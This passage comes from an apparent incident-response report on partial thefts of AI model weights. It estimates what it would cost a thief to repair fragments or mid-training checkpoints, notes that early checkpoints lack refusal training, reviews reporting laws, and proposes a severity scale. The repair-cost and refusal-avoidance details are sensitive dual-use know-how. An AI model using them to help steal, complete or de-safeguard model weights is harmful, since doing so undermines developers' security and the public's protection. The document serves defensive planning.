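| Configuration, familiar architecture | The model fails or produces nonsense until the thief finds the missing settings, probably within days if the weights are complete. | Moderate. The shapes settle most of it, but the time is an estimate. |
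| Configuration, unpublished architecture | The thief may need skilled researchers to work out how the model runs. | Weak. The Marin run shows that a model can adapt to one change, not that a thief can infer an unknown design. |

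## How much a checkpoint from the middle of training is worth

A thief who copies every weight and companion file from the middle of training still lacks the training that the developer had not yet done. If the developer had used a share f of the total compute when it saved the checkpoint, a thief who can repeat the rest of the run needs at most the remaining 1 − f. The recovery cost ratio is therefore at most 0.5 at the halfway point and 0.1 when nine tenths of the compute has been used.

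The ability a checkpoint lacks isn't proportional to the compute it lacks, because developers train in stages that teach different things. Pre-training on trillions of tokens of general text uses most of the compute in many projects. A short stage called mid-training often follows, on selected text rich in maths, code and questions with answers. The result is the base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Post-training then teaches it to answer questions, reason and use tools. An incident team has to know which stage the stolen checkpoint comes from before it can say what the thief lacks.

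### The loss gap during pre-training

Pre-training lowers the loss, the average error in predicting the next token, and perplexity is e raised to that loss. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted a formula, or scaling law, to their final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor that no amount of either can lower. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the software behind the original fit had stopped too early. They recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again:

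L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights and its developer trains it on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per weight, which is about the optimal ratio under the new fit. The three terms are 1.817, 0.081 and 0.075, and the loss is 1.974. Stopping early changes only the last term. At half the tokens, that term is 2^0.3658 = 1.29 times as large, which adds 0.022 to the loss.

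| Share of tokens | Predicted loss | Gap to the finished model | Gap with the 2022 coefficients | Perplexity | Fully trained model with the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.024 | 0.050 | 0.069 | 7.57 | 18 billion weights |
| 50% | 1.996 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 7.36 | 36 billion |
| 90% | 1.977 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 7.22 | 63 billion |
| 100% | 1.974 | 0 | 0 | 7.20 | 70 billion |

Even the quarter-trained checkpoint counts as fully recovered if the tolerance is a difference of 0.5 in perplexity, the example Long and colleagues gave. That tolerance is too loose here, as the last column shows by listing the size of a model that would reach the same loss after training on all 1.4 trillion tokens. Stopping at half the tokens raises the loss about as much as halving the model, and few buyers would treat a 36-billion-weight model as a substitute for one of 70 billion.

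Such differences are hard to see in the loss because it is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy. If the whole gap of 0.022 came from the 1% of tokens in the hard steps of a calculation, the half-trained model's loss on those tokens would be 2.2 higher than the finished model's. The half-trained model would give the right token about a ninth of the probability that the finished model does.

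At this size the formula is extrapolating, since Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with up to about 16 billion weights on up to about 500 billion tokens. A later re-test, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), confirmed their advice on how to divide compute between model size and amount of training text.

### Why a mid-run checkpoint looks worse than it is

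The formula describes finished runs, in which engineers have usually lowered the learning rate towards the end. A high rate keeps the weights jumping around a good solution, and smaller steps let them settle into it. The weights in a checkpoint from the middle of a run have not yet settled, so its measured loss is higher than the table predicts.

Missing the final reduction in learning rate can raise a checkpoint's loss more than the missing text does. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Yano, Kiyono and colleagues trained models of 1 and 8 billion weights with and without this reduction. With a constant learning rate, the loss was 0.07 higher for the smaller model and 0.13 higher for the larger one than with the best schedule that included a reduction. By comparison, the formula gives a gap of 0.05 for a model that has seen only a quarter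 of its tokens. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026), a study of bilingual training, uses a constant learning rate throughout because checkpoints from different points of a falling schedule are not directly comparable.

A thief can supply the settling with little extra training. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) compared the usual gradual decline in learning rate with a constant rate followed by a short cooldown. A cooldown over the last 20% of steps matched the gradual decline almost perfectly, and in one run of 20 billion tokens a 5% cooldown came close. For the half-trained checkpoint in the table, a 5% cooldown would take about 37 billion tokens, or 2.6% of the planned run, and a 20% cooldown would take 175 billion. To learn what a stolen checkpoint can do, its developer should run the same cooldown on its own copy before testing it.

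### What the open runs show

A few laboratories publish checkpoints from throughout their training runs, so the formula's predictions can be checked against real models. The Pythia models of 2023 are an early example. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) still uses three of them, alongside newer models from the LLM360 project and the OLMo family, whose code, data and checkpoints the Allen Institute for AI publishes.

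*How2Everything* (2026) tested OLMo 2 checkpoints on writing how-to procedures. The 7-billion-weight model scored 4.74 after a tenth of its pre-training steps, 7.10 after a fifth, 8.84 after four fifths and 10.43 at the end. A thief who stole the checkpoint from the one-fifth mark would have a model that scored about two thirds as high as the finished one. The last fifth of the steps added 1.59 points, nearly as much as the 1.74 added over the previous three fifths. The falling learning rate may explain part of that gain.

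Mid-training changes the scores far more per token. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives results for several open models before and after the later stages of their base training. The maths and code scores in the table are averages over groups of tests.

| Model | Tokens seen | Maths | Code | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.9 → 6.0 trillion | 23.5 → 59.8 | 19.8 → 31.9 | 62.3 → 66.9 |
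| Olmo 3 32B | 5.5 → 5.7 trillion | 48.4 → 69.7 | 29.8 → 39.7 | 71.7 → 76.9 |
| Marin 32B | 5.4 → 6.5 trillion | 25.8 → 49.3 | 13.9 → 30.8 | 69.5 → 75.7 |
| K2 V2 70B | 12.3 → 15 trillion | 46.1 → 72.8 | 35.4 → 38.3 | 75.2 → 75.6 |

Someone who copied Olmo 3 7B just before mid-training would have had a model trained on 98% of the tokens, but with well under half of the maths score it reached after mid-training. Part of that gain came from practice, since the mid-training text contains many maths and code problems in the style of the tests. The thief could still have added the missing ability easily, because mid-training used only 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the run, and the Allen Institute publishes the text. Commercial developers keep their mid-training text secret, but someone who stole one of their checkpoints could use the Allen Institute's instead. Weak maths scores are therefore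 a poor reason to rate a late pre-training checkpoint as harmless.

A thief with an earlier checkpoint could finish the run, which would take the rest of the compute and trillions of tokens of text. The Allen Institute's published pre-training mix has about 6 trillion tokens, though it may be worse than the developer's own data. Alternatively, the thief could skip the remaining pre-training and run only a cooldown and mid-training. This would take a few per cent of the original compute and produce something like a smaller finished model.

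### When less pre-training gives a better model

In one well-known case, an unfinished checkpoint was more useful than the finished one. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. Before this instruction training, the model had improved steadily as it was trained on more text. Afterward, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one from 2.3 trillion, by up to 3 percentage points on AlpacaEval, which rates answers to instructions, and by about 2 points on standard question sets. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint was only about as good as the one from 1.5 trillion.

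Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. In smaller models they trained themselves, they added random noise to the weights and found that the same amount of noise did more damage the longer the model had trained. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so past some point the damage it does outweighs the gain from extra pre-training.

The result does not carry over directly to frontier models. OLMo-1B was trained on about 3,000 tokens per weight, 150 times the ratio in the earlier example, and Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens. They also note that the OLMo checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later checkpoints had both more training text and smaller steps, and the two effects are confounded.

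Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the smaller steps matter more than the text. Their explanation rests on how sharply the loss rises when the weights move. Near its best value, a single weight w might have a loss of ½hw², where h measures the sharpness. A training step with learning rate η then gives

w ← w − ηhw = (1 − ηh)w

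Training can't settle anywhere with sharpness h above 2/η, where η is the learning rate, because every step would overshoot the minimum and land farther from it than it started. The limit is 20 at η = 0.1 and 200 at η = 0.01. Lowering the learning rate therefore lets the model settle into a sharper minimum, but fine-tuning with larger steps then pushes it out, and it loses some of what it had learned. The limit holds exactly only for simple training methods, and Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that no one has proved that language models follow it.

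Their measurements fit the explanation. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, sharpness barely changed while the learning rate was constant, then rose steeply once the rate fell. The damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Most of their models had 1 to 3 billion weights, and they describe the evidence as correlational.

Yano and colleagues' experiment gives more direct support, because they varied the learning-rate schedule and kept the text the same. Their models with a constant learning rate had the worst loss after pre-training, but after instruction training they beat the best of the others by 0.3 points at 1 billion weights and 1.1 points at 8 billion. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), a study of OLMo checkpoints fine-tuned on maths problems, also found that longer pre-training can make fine-tuning less stable.

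A stolen checkpoint saved before the learning rate fell may therefore look worse than the finished base model but be slightly better to build on. The advantage is about a point in these tests, much less than mid-training adds. A thief with a finished base model can also avoid some of the damage from fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues found that smaller fine-tuning steps preserve more of the original ability, and *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found less degradation when the switch from pre-training text to instructions was gradual.

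### How much of the work a base model contains

A thief with a finished base model only has to do the post-training. How much that saves depends on how the developer split its compute between pretraining and post-training, and published figures for that split vary greatly.

Ettinger and colleagues report that training Olmo 3 Think 32B, a reasoning model, took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Pre-training took about 47 of those days, including mid-training and a stage that teaches the model to handle long documents. Post-training took about nine. It probably used a smaller share of the GPU-hours than of the days, because several of its jobs ran on only part of the cluster.

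DeepSeek reported an even smaller share. The $5.6 million discussed earlier was for the final training run of its V3 model, and the company reported in a 2025 *Nature* paper that turning V3's base into the reasoning model R1 cost $294,000.

Cursor, which sells a programming tool, instead built its Composer 2 model of March 2026 from Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot publishes. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor first continued pre-training on text rich in code and then ran large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful work. Cursor's launch post didn't name Kimi, and the company confirmed that it had used the model after a developer found an identifier in its interface. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot said the use was part of an authorised commercial partnership.

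Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the work came from the base, but reports differ on what that quarter measures. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) describes it as a share of pre-training, and Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* describes it as a share of the final model's total training compute. The second reading fits better with the figure for Composer 2.5, released in May on the same base. According to handyai (2026) in the newsletter *Model Drop*, Cursor's own training made up 85% of that model's compute.

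| Model | Share of training in the base | Ratio for a thief who has the base and wants the final model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% of reported cost | 0.05 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 84% of days | 0.16 |
| Composer 2 | about 25% of compute | 0.75 |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% of compute | 0.85 |

A base model stolen from a developer like Cursor saves the thief a much smaller share of the total training work than one stolen from a developer like DeepSeek. The developer knows how it divided its training work between the base model and later stages, so its incident team can calculate this share instead of using another developer's figure.

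Compute is also an imperfect guide to ability. The Decoder reports that Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 44.2 for Composer 1.5 and 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reports that Composer's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, rose from 47.9 to 61.7. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents. None of these comparisons includes Kimi K2.5, so they don't show how much of Composer's ability came from Cursor's training and how much from Moonshot's. Rush reports that a lower pre-training loss led to better results after reinforcement learning, so a thief with a large budget for post-training would still gain from a better base model.

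The Olmo models show more clearly what post-training adds. As base models, OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3 32B scored similarly on MMLU, at 75.0 and 76.2, though Olmo 3 was much better at code. On the 2025 AIME maths competition, the instruction-following version of OLMo 2 solved 0.9% of the problems, while the latest reasoning version of Olmo 3 solved 78.1%. Post-training doesn't account for the whole difference, because Olmo 3's mid-training had already included some worked reasoning. But the comparison shows that a base model's exam scores are a poor guide to how well it can reason after post-training.

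### Part-way through post-training

Ettinger and colleagues also tested Olmo 3 Think 32B after each stage of post-training. The stages were supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, then preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning. The team ran reinforcement learning for 750 steps before the first release and later extended it to 2,300.

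| After | AIME 2025 | IFBench (precise instructions) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | MMLU | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.2 | 37.0 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 64.8 |
| Preference training | 70.7 | 34.4 | 81.9 | 85.2 | 65.3 |
| 750 steps of reinforcement learning | 72.5 | 47.6 | 83.5 | 85.4 | 68.8 |
| 2,300 steps | 78.1 | 68.1 | 83.3 | 86.4 | 83.6 |

The first stage brought the model to 85% of its final AIME score. The team tried four learning rates, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, so a single run cost about $18,000 at the same $2 per GPU-hour, less than 1% of the original $2.75 million. The low cost depends on good examples, many of which contain long reasoning written by other models. The Allen Institute publishes its set, so a thief with a strong base model could use it immediately.

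The later stages of training cost more for smaller gains in most skills. The extra reinforcement learning took 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about $226,000. A thief who held the 750-step checkpoint and wanted the final model would face a recovery cost ratio of about 0.08. That checkpoint already had 93% of the final model's AIME score and 70% of its score on following precise instructions. One chat score fell by five points during the extra training.

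A stolen copy of a model like Composer 2, which used most of its compute in the later stages of training, could lack much more of the final model's ability if it was taken early in reinforcement learning. The developer of such a model has saved checkpoints from its own run and can measure the gap in each skill directly by comparing their scores.

### A checkpoint of a model nobody sells yet

Most unfinished checkpoints are of models their developers have not released, and an unfinished new model can be better than a finished old one. Besiroglu and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how early this can happen. If the successor to the 70-billion-weight model has twice as many weights and its developer plans to train it on twice as much text, the new model matches the old one's final loss after about 28% of its planned training tokens. This assumes that the text is of the same quality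 and that the unfinished model gets a cooldown.

The thief would still have to do the mid-training and post-training that the predecessor has already had. The copy would then be about as capable as the product on sale, and any further pre-training would make it better. That could justify months of work for a laboratory whose own models trail the frontier, as the earlier comparison between a repair and a free download suggests.

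The lead is temporary, so the release date affects the rating. If the developer releases the finished model two months after the theft, a checkpoint from a third of the way through training loses most of its worth as a source of a working model.

### A checkpoint with no refusals to remove

Developers train released models to refuse dangerous requests, mostly during post-training. A checkpoint saved earlier has had no such training, and a base model has had almost none, so the thief has little or no refusal training to undo and can leave refusals out of the examples used to teach the model to follow instructions.

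A checkpoint that doesn't yet refuse requests saves most thieves little compute, because fine-tuning can also remove refusals from a finished model. The larger danger is a checkpoint that has gained most of its abilities before most of its safety training. Olmo 3 Think came close to this. Between steps 750 and 2,300 of reinforcement learning, its AIME score rose by 5.6 points and its safety score by 14.8. The safety score is not a simple count of refusals, and other developers may do safety training earlier.

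Some safeguards don't depend on which checkpoint the thief took. If the developer removed text about weapons from the pre-training data, both the early checkpoint and the final model lack that knowledge. Filters that screen requests and answers run on the developer's servers, separately from the weights, so a thief escapes them with any copy. The most serious case is the theft of an internal version, kept for research or testing, that has finished its ability training but was never trained to refuse requests. It may be stored with ordinary checkpoints under a similar name, so an incident team should check whether it was among the stolen files.

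## How to rate the severity of a partial theft

After working out what a thief copied, a developer still has to decide whether the law requires it to report the theft and how much effort to put into responding. Under the American state laws, the duty to report depends on whether anyone was harmed, and under the European rules it depends on whether weights left secure storage. Neither test helps a team judge how bad a partial loss is.

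### What the law counts as a theft of weights

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The shared wording comes from California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025. According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), developers must report any "critical safety incident", which covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and copying or changing them, only if this "results in death or bodily injury". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois' SB 315 have the same condition. For Illinois, it appears both in the text before enactment, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and in the enacted version, according to *Big tech, meet big oversight*, an overview by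 the law firm McDonald Hopkins.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has no such condition. Companies that sign it promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of model weights. Its glossary defines exfiltration as access to, or transfer of, "weights or associated assets" from secure storage by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself.

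| Rule | Which thefts of weights count | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Those that result in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one has occurred |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | 72 hours after the developer has facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred |
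| EU code of practice | Any unauthorised access or transfer | Five days after the company becomes aware |

The three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted Illinois law uses the 72-hour period.

None of these definitions distinguishes part of a model from the whole. The state laws define a model weight as a single "numerical parameter", so under a literal reading, a thief who takes one layer has taken model weights, as has a thief who takes all eighty. Whether this clause applies depends on injury. A developer that lost its complete flagship model would have nothing to report under it if nobody had been hurt. If someone repaired a stolen fragment a year later and used the result to hurt people, the clause would apply, provided the developer could connect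 the harm to the theft.

The 24-hour rule has a gap for the same reason. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk, but a theft of weights doesn't become a critical safety incident until it has injured someone. Financial damage to the developer doesn't make it one either. The laws also cover harm from a catastrophic risk, which can mean more than $1 billion in property damage, but lost equity value doesn't count towards that amount, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. The New York and Illinois texts contain the same exclusion.

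A checkpoint stolen in the middle of training may not legally be a frontier model. If a developer plans a run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations, the halfway checkpoint has used only 0.8 × 10^26. The developer already has the duties of a frontier developer, because the definition includes anyone who intends to pass the threshold, but lawyers could disagree about whether the theft of that checkpoint counts.

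New York's first test was closer to the question an incident team faces. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the 2025 bill covered any theft of weights that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and the National Law Review describes the same test in the act as first signed. A developer would have had 72 hours to decide whether the theft of a fragment met this test. The legislature then adopted California's wording, in an amendment that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes as bringing the two laws closer together. The test could widen again, because the New York office that will receive the reports may consider additional reporting requirements.

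The European code leaves less room to argue that a partial theft is exempt. Its glossary says that "including" introduces the minimum a term covers, so a signatory can't easily claim that a particular exfiltration of weights was not a serious breach. Access alone is enough, so an interrupted copy is probably an incident and not a "near miss", the code's term for a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. The code doesn't define "associated assets", so it's unclear whether they include a tokenizer or optimizer state. The deadline applies when the involvement of the signatory's model "led to" the breach, which describes a model copying itself better than an outsider copying it, although the glossary expressly covers both.

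Signing the code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will assume a company that follows the code complies with the EU's AI Act, although under the code's own terms adherence isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. A report's level of detail should suit the severity of the incident, but the code's reporting measures leave the company to judge how severe the loss of sixty layers is.

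### What the developers' policies add

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes separate incident response plans for AI safety and cybersecurity. Under the AI safety plan, staff decide whether an event qualifies as an AI safety incident and how severe it is, then check whether each relevant law requires a report. The framework's description of this process gives no severity levels. Its published tiers grade model capabilities, such as how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

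These tiers are part of a wider system. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company was preparing another version of the framework.

Version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 26 May 2026. In its post on version 3, Anthropic says the policy was originally based on if-then commitments, under which the company introduces stricter safeguards, including some against theft, if a model passes a capability level. Like OpenAI's tiers, these levels were designed to decide how carefully a company should guard a model, but an incident team can also use them to judge how serious a theft is. The theft of half of a model that can help make biological weapons may deserve more attention than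 the theft of a whole model that can't.

Anthropic's October 2024 plans also included placing fake model weights where an intruder might find them, so that any access would raise an alarm. A company that uses such decoys should check whether the thief copied one.

### Four levels and six questions

The scale below is a proposal based on the experiments in earlier sections. No regulator or developer has adopted it, and another team could reasonably set different boundaries between the severity levels.

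| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| Critical | Someone likely to hold the files could have a model about as good as the stolen one within weeks, for 1% or less of the original compute |
| High | A well-equipped laboratory or a state could turn the files into a model better than its alternatives, for much less than the cost of training one |
| Moderate | No likely holder would gain from a repair, but the files reveal something that isn't public |
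| Low | The files add nothing to what anyone can download |

The levels don't reflect how dangerous the model is, so a team should raise the rating by one level if the model has passed one of the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities and no open-weight model has.

To place a breach on the scale, the team needs to answer six questions:

1. Which tensors left, and at how many bits per weight? The answer should cover every transfer from the same version of the model, including any from earlier breaches.
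2. How far had training got? An early checkpoint lacks ability that the thief would have to add.
3. Do the pieces fit each other? Files from different versions may not, nor may files from different rounds of a scrambling defence.
4. What may the thief already hold? An earlier version of the model, the training code or recorded internal activity can make a repair far cheaper.
5. What can the thief afford, or someone who might buy the files? Computing power matters here, and so do training data and people who have trained a large model.
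6. Which harms need no working model? The files may expose a new design or traces of the training data, or give an attacker a way to study the model the company still serves.

The first three answers give a rough repair cost. The fourth may reduce that cost, and the fifth compares it with the budget of a likely holder. The sixth can keep a breach rated as moderate even if nobody could ever repair the model.

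Confidence in the rating needs its own rule, because a team can know exactly which files were stolen and still have little idea what it would cost the thief to repair the checkpoint. Confidence is high when the file logs are complete and direct evidence supports the repair cost. It is low when the team doesn't know what was stolen, or when its range of repair costs covers two severity levels. Otherwise, it is medium.

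### Five breaches of one model

Suppose again that the model has one trillion parameters and 80 layers, and that its compute cost $100 million. Pre-training and mid-training took three months and cost $90 million, and post-training cost the other $10 million. The company has published the tokenizer and doesn't scramble its weights. The best open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier. Nobody has identified the thief, so the team must allow for a buyer with a data centre, and it assumes the data centre is a quarter the size of the developer's.

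| Breach | Size | Rating | Confidence | Fact that would change the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights of the finished model, no optimizer state | 2 TB | Critical | High | The files held disguised weights, and the key stayed out of reach |
| Layers 1–60 of the finished model | 1.5 TB | High | Low | The thief also has an earlier version of the model |
| One of eight slices of every matrix | 250 GB | Moderate | Medium | The same intruder copied the other slices on other days |
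| Full checkpoint from halfway through pre-training | 12 TB | High | Medium | The developer releases the finished model soon |
| Unknown content | 250 GB | Critical, provisionally | Low | The intruder could not run programs where the company kept the weights |

The largest transfer is not the worst, and the two transfers of 250 GB have different ratings.

**All weights, no optimizer state.** The missing optimizer state doesn't lower the rating, because the thief can run the model without it. Stored at 32 bits, the weights would make up a third of a training checkpoint, so an early report might wrongly describe the theft as partial. A thief can compress the weights to 4 bits, which would just fit in the memory of seven 80 GB GPUs, and many criminal groups could rent that many. Disguising the weights would lower the rating only if nobody has broken the method used.

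If the transfer ran in order and stopped after 60 of 80 layers, the thief lacks the last 20 layers and the output matrix. Keeping the stolen layers fixed and training only the missing parts takes about half the usual compute per token. If the new layers need a tenth of the original training text, the repair costs about $4.5 million, and the assumed buyer could finish it in about 18 days. If they need all of the text, the repair costs $45 million and takes six months. In either case, the model would then need some post-training.

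For a model already on sale, a repair is worth making only if it beats using an open-weight model four months behind. The cheaper repair would easily pass that test and the more expensive one would fail it, so the rating could be high or moderate, with low confidence. The thief's own budget has little effect on the rating, because a thief who can't pay for a repair could still sell the files. The European code expects companies to plan for a non-state attacker with ten professionals and up to €1 million, which wouldn't cover even the cheaper repair.

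If the thief also has an earlier version that the developer trained further to make this model, the last 20 layers of that version could replace the missing ones, and the breach would probably be critical. If the first 20 layers were missing instead, the repair would cost more.

A thief who steals one slice of every matrix has 12.5% of the weights, spread over all 80 layers. Training the other seven eighths takes 230 units of work, or 96% of the 240 in ordinary training: 80 for the outputs, 80 for the error signal and 70 for the weight changes. Even if the stolen slice halved the amount of text needed, the repair would cost about $43 million, and there is no experimental evidence that so thin a slice would help that much. A laboratory with that budget could instead spend it on a model of its own design.

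The theft of one of a checkpoint's eight slices rates as moderate because the shapes and stored positions of the tensors reveal the model's design. The rating could be low if the design is conventional. But eight such thefts, each of a different slice, would amount to the whole model, and a team that rated each one separately would record eight moderate incidents and miss that together they are critical. The team should revise the rating after each new theft from the same version of the model.

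A thief who steals a checkpoint from halfway through pre-training, with every weight and the optimizer state, can use it in two ways. Finishing the run would cost $45 million for the rest of pre-training and $10 million for post-training, and would take the assumed buyer about seven months. Letting the weights settle with a short cooldown, then going straight to mid-training and post-training, would cost about $14 million and take about two months.

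The cheaper method produces a weaker model than the finished one, but it should still be better than the product now on sale, based on the earlier estimate for a successor with twice the weights and twice the text. If the thief has the data loader's files, they would help with either method. The breach therefore rates high, but that rating depends largely on the checkpoint being ahead of anything public. If the developer releases the finished model within two months, the thief will have spent $14 million on a model weaker than the released one.

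**250 GB of unknown content.** A transfer of this size could hold anything from the whole model to no weights at all. The team can often settle the question by checking a few things in order:

- Logs on the storage servers may list the files that the intruder opened.
- The exact number of bytes may match a file in storage. If it equals the size of one of the eight 16-bit files, the intruder probably copied that file, since a compressed copy would be unlikely to come out at the same size.
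- The company may have made its own 2-bit copy, perhaps for a customer. The Mistral leak came through a customer's employee, so the search should extend to partners' machines.
- Records of the programs run beside the weights may show whether the intruder could have compressed them on site.

If no ready-made copy existed and the intruder couldn't have made one, the rating falls to moderate. Until the team knows, it is safer to rate the theft critical, because the worst explanation is realistic and machines may overwrite the logs that could rule it out.

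### Whether to rate by the worst case

Some people would extend that reasoning to all five breaches and rate every partial theft by the worst thing that could plausibly follow. A thief keeps the files indefinitely and may find the rest later, and repair methods improve. If algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given result every eight months, as an estimate cited earlier suggests, the $45 million repair of the 60-layer model would cost about $11 million after sixteen months. Another reason for caution is that partial hiding schemes have protected models less than their designers assumed.

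According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has taken this approach with its own models, treating a model as past a capability threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* likewise includes a precautionary principle for risks that can't yet be fully assessed from the scientific data.

The argument from better repair methods is weakened by the fact that open-weight models improve too. If they stay four months behind the best closed models, then after sixteen months the best free model would be a year ahead of the stolen one, and a buyer who wanted the best model available would have no reason to spend even $11 million. The argument still holds for dangers that don't depend on the stolen model being ahead. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen will be as dangerous in two years as it is today,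 unless a free model can do the same by then. For most other models, a fragment loses value over time.

Rating every fragment as a total loss also has drawbacks. The engineers who investigate a breach are often the ones who would close the hole the intruder used, and if every incident is rated critical, they can't use the rating to decide where to start. Under the European code, an unresolved incident requires an updated report at least every four weeks. The code's recitals cover precaution, but they also call for assessment in proportion to the risk.

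Overstating the severity of a theft also damages public trust. A company that announces the loss of its model, then explains that the thief has only an eighth of each matrix, will find it harder to convince people the next time. Overstating a fragment's worth might even help the thief find a buyer. But an understatement that later proves wrong would damage trust at least as much, and outsiders whom the model might harm have more reason than the company to prefer overstatement.

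Much of the disagreement comes from using one rating for decisions with very different costs. Suppose that, in the worst case, an intruder is still copying a model and stopping the copying would save the company $30 million. A measure that would stop it is worth taking if the chance of the worst case is greater than the measure's cost divided by $30 million. Blocking transfers from the weight storage for two days might cost $300,000, so it is worth doing if that chance is above 1%. Rebuilding every server that can reach the weights might cost $15 million, so the chance would have to be above 50%. The team should therefore base the decision to block transfers on the worst case and the decision to rebuild servers on its best estimate.

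A team can record two ratings, its best estimate and the worst plausible case. Someone could in principle complete any fragment, so "plausible" needs a limit. A case can reasonably count as plausible if the team can name a kind of holder, a way to complete the model and a cost that this holder could pay, or can point to missing evidence that would settle the matter. The unidentified 250 GB meets this test, but the slice of every matrix meets it only if other slices are also missing.

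A company loses less public trust by telling a regulator about the worst plausible case than by announcing it. All three state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests and let developers amend them, and the European code provides for first reports with gaps that later reports fill. A company can therefore give regulators both ratings early, even where the law doesn't yet require a report, and say publicly only what it has confirmed.

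The team should set a date to review both ratings, and should also revisit them when it identifies the thief, finds another transfer from the same version or learns of a cheaper way to repair partial models. It can lower them when an open-weight model becomes as capable as the stolen one, although traces of private training data in the files would still be just as sensitive.
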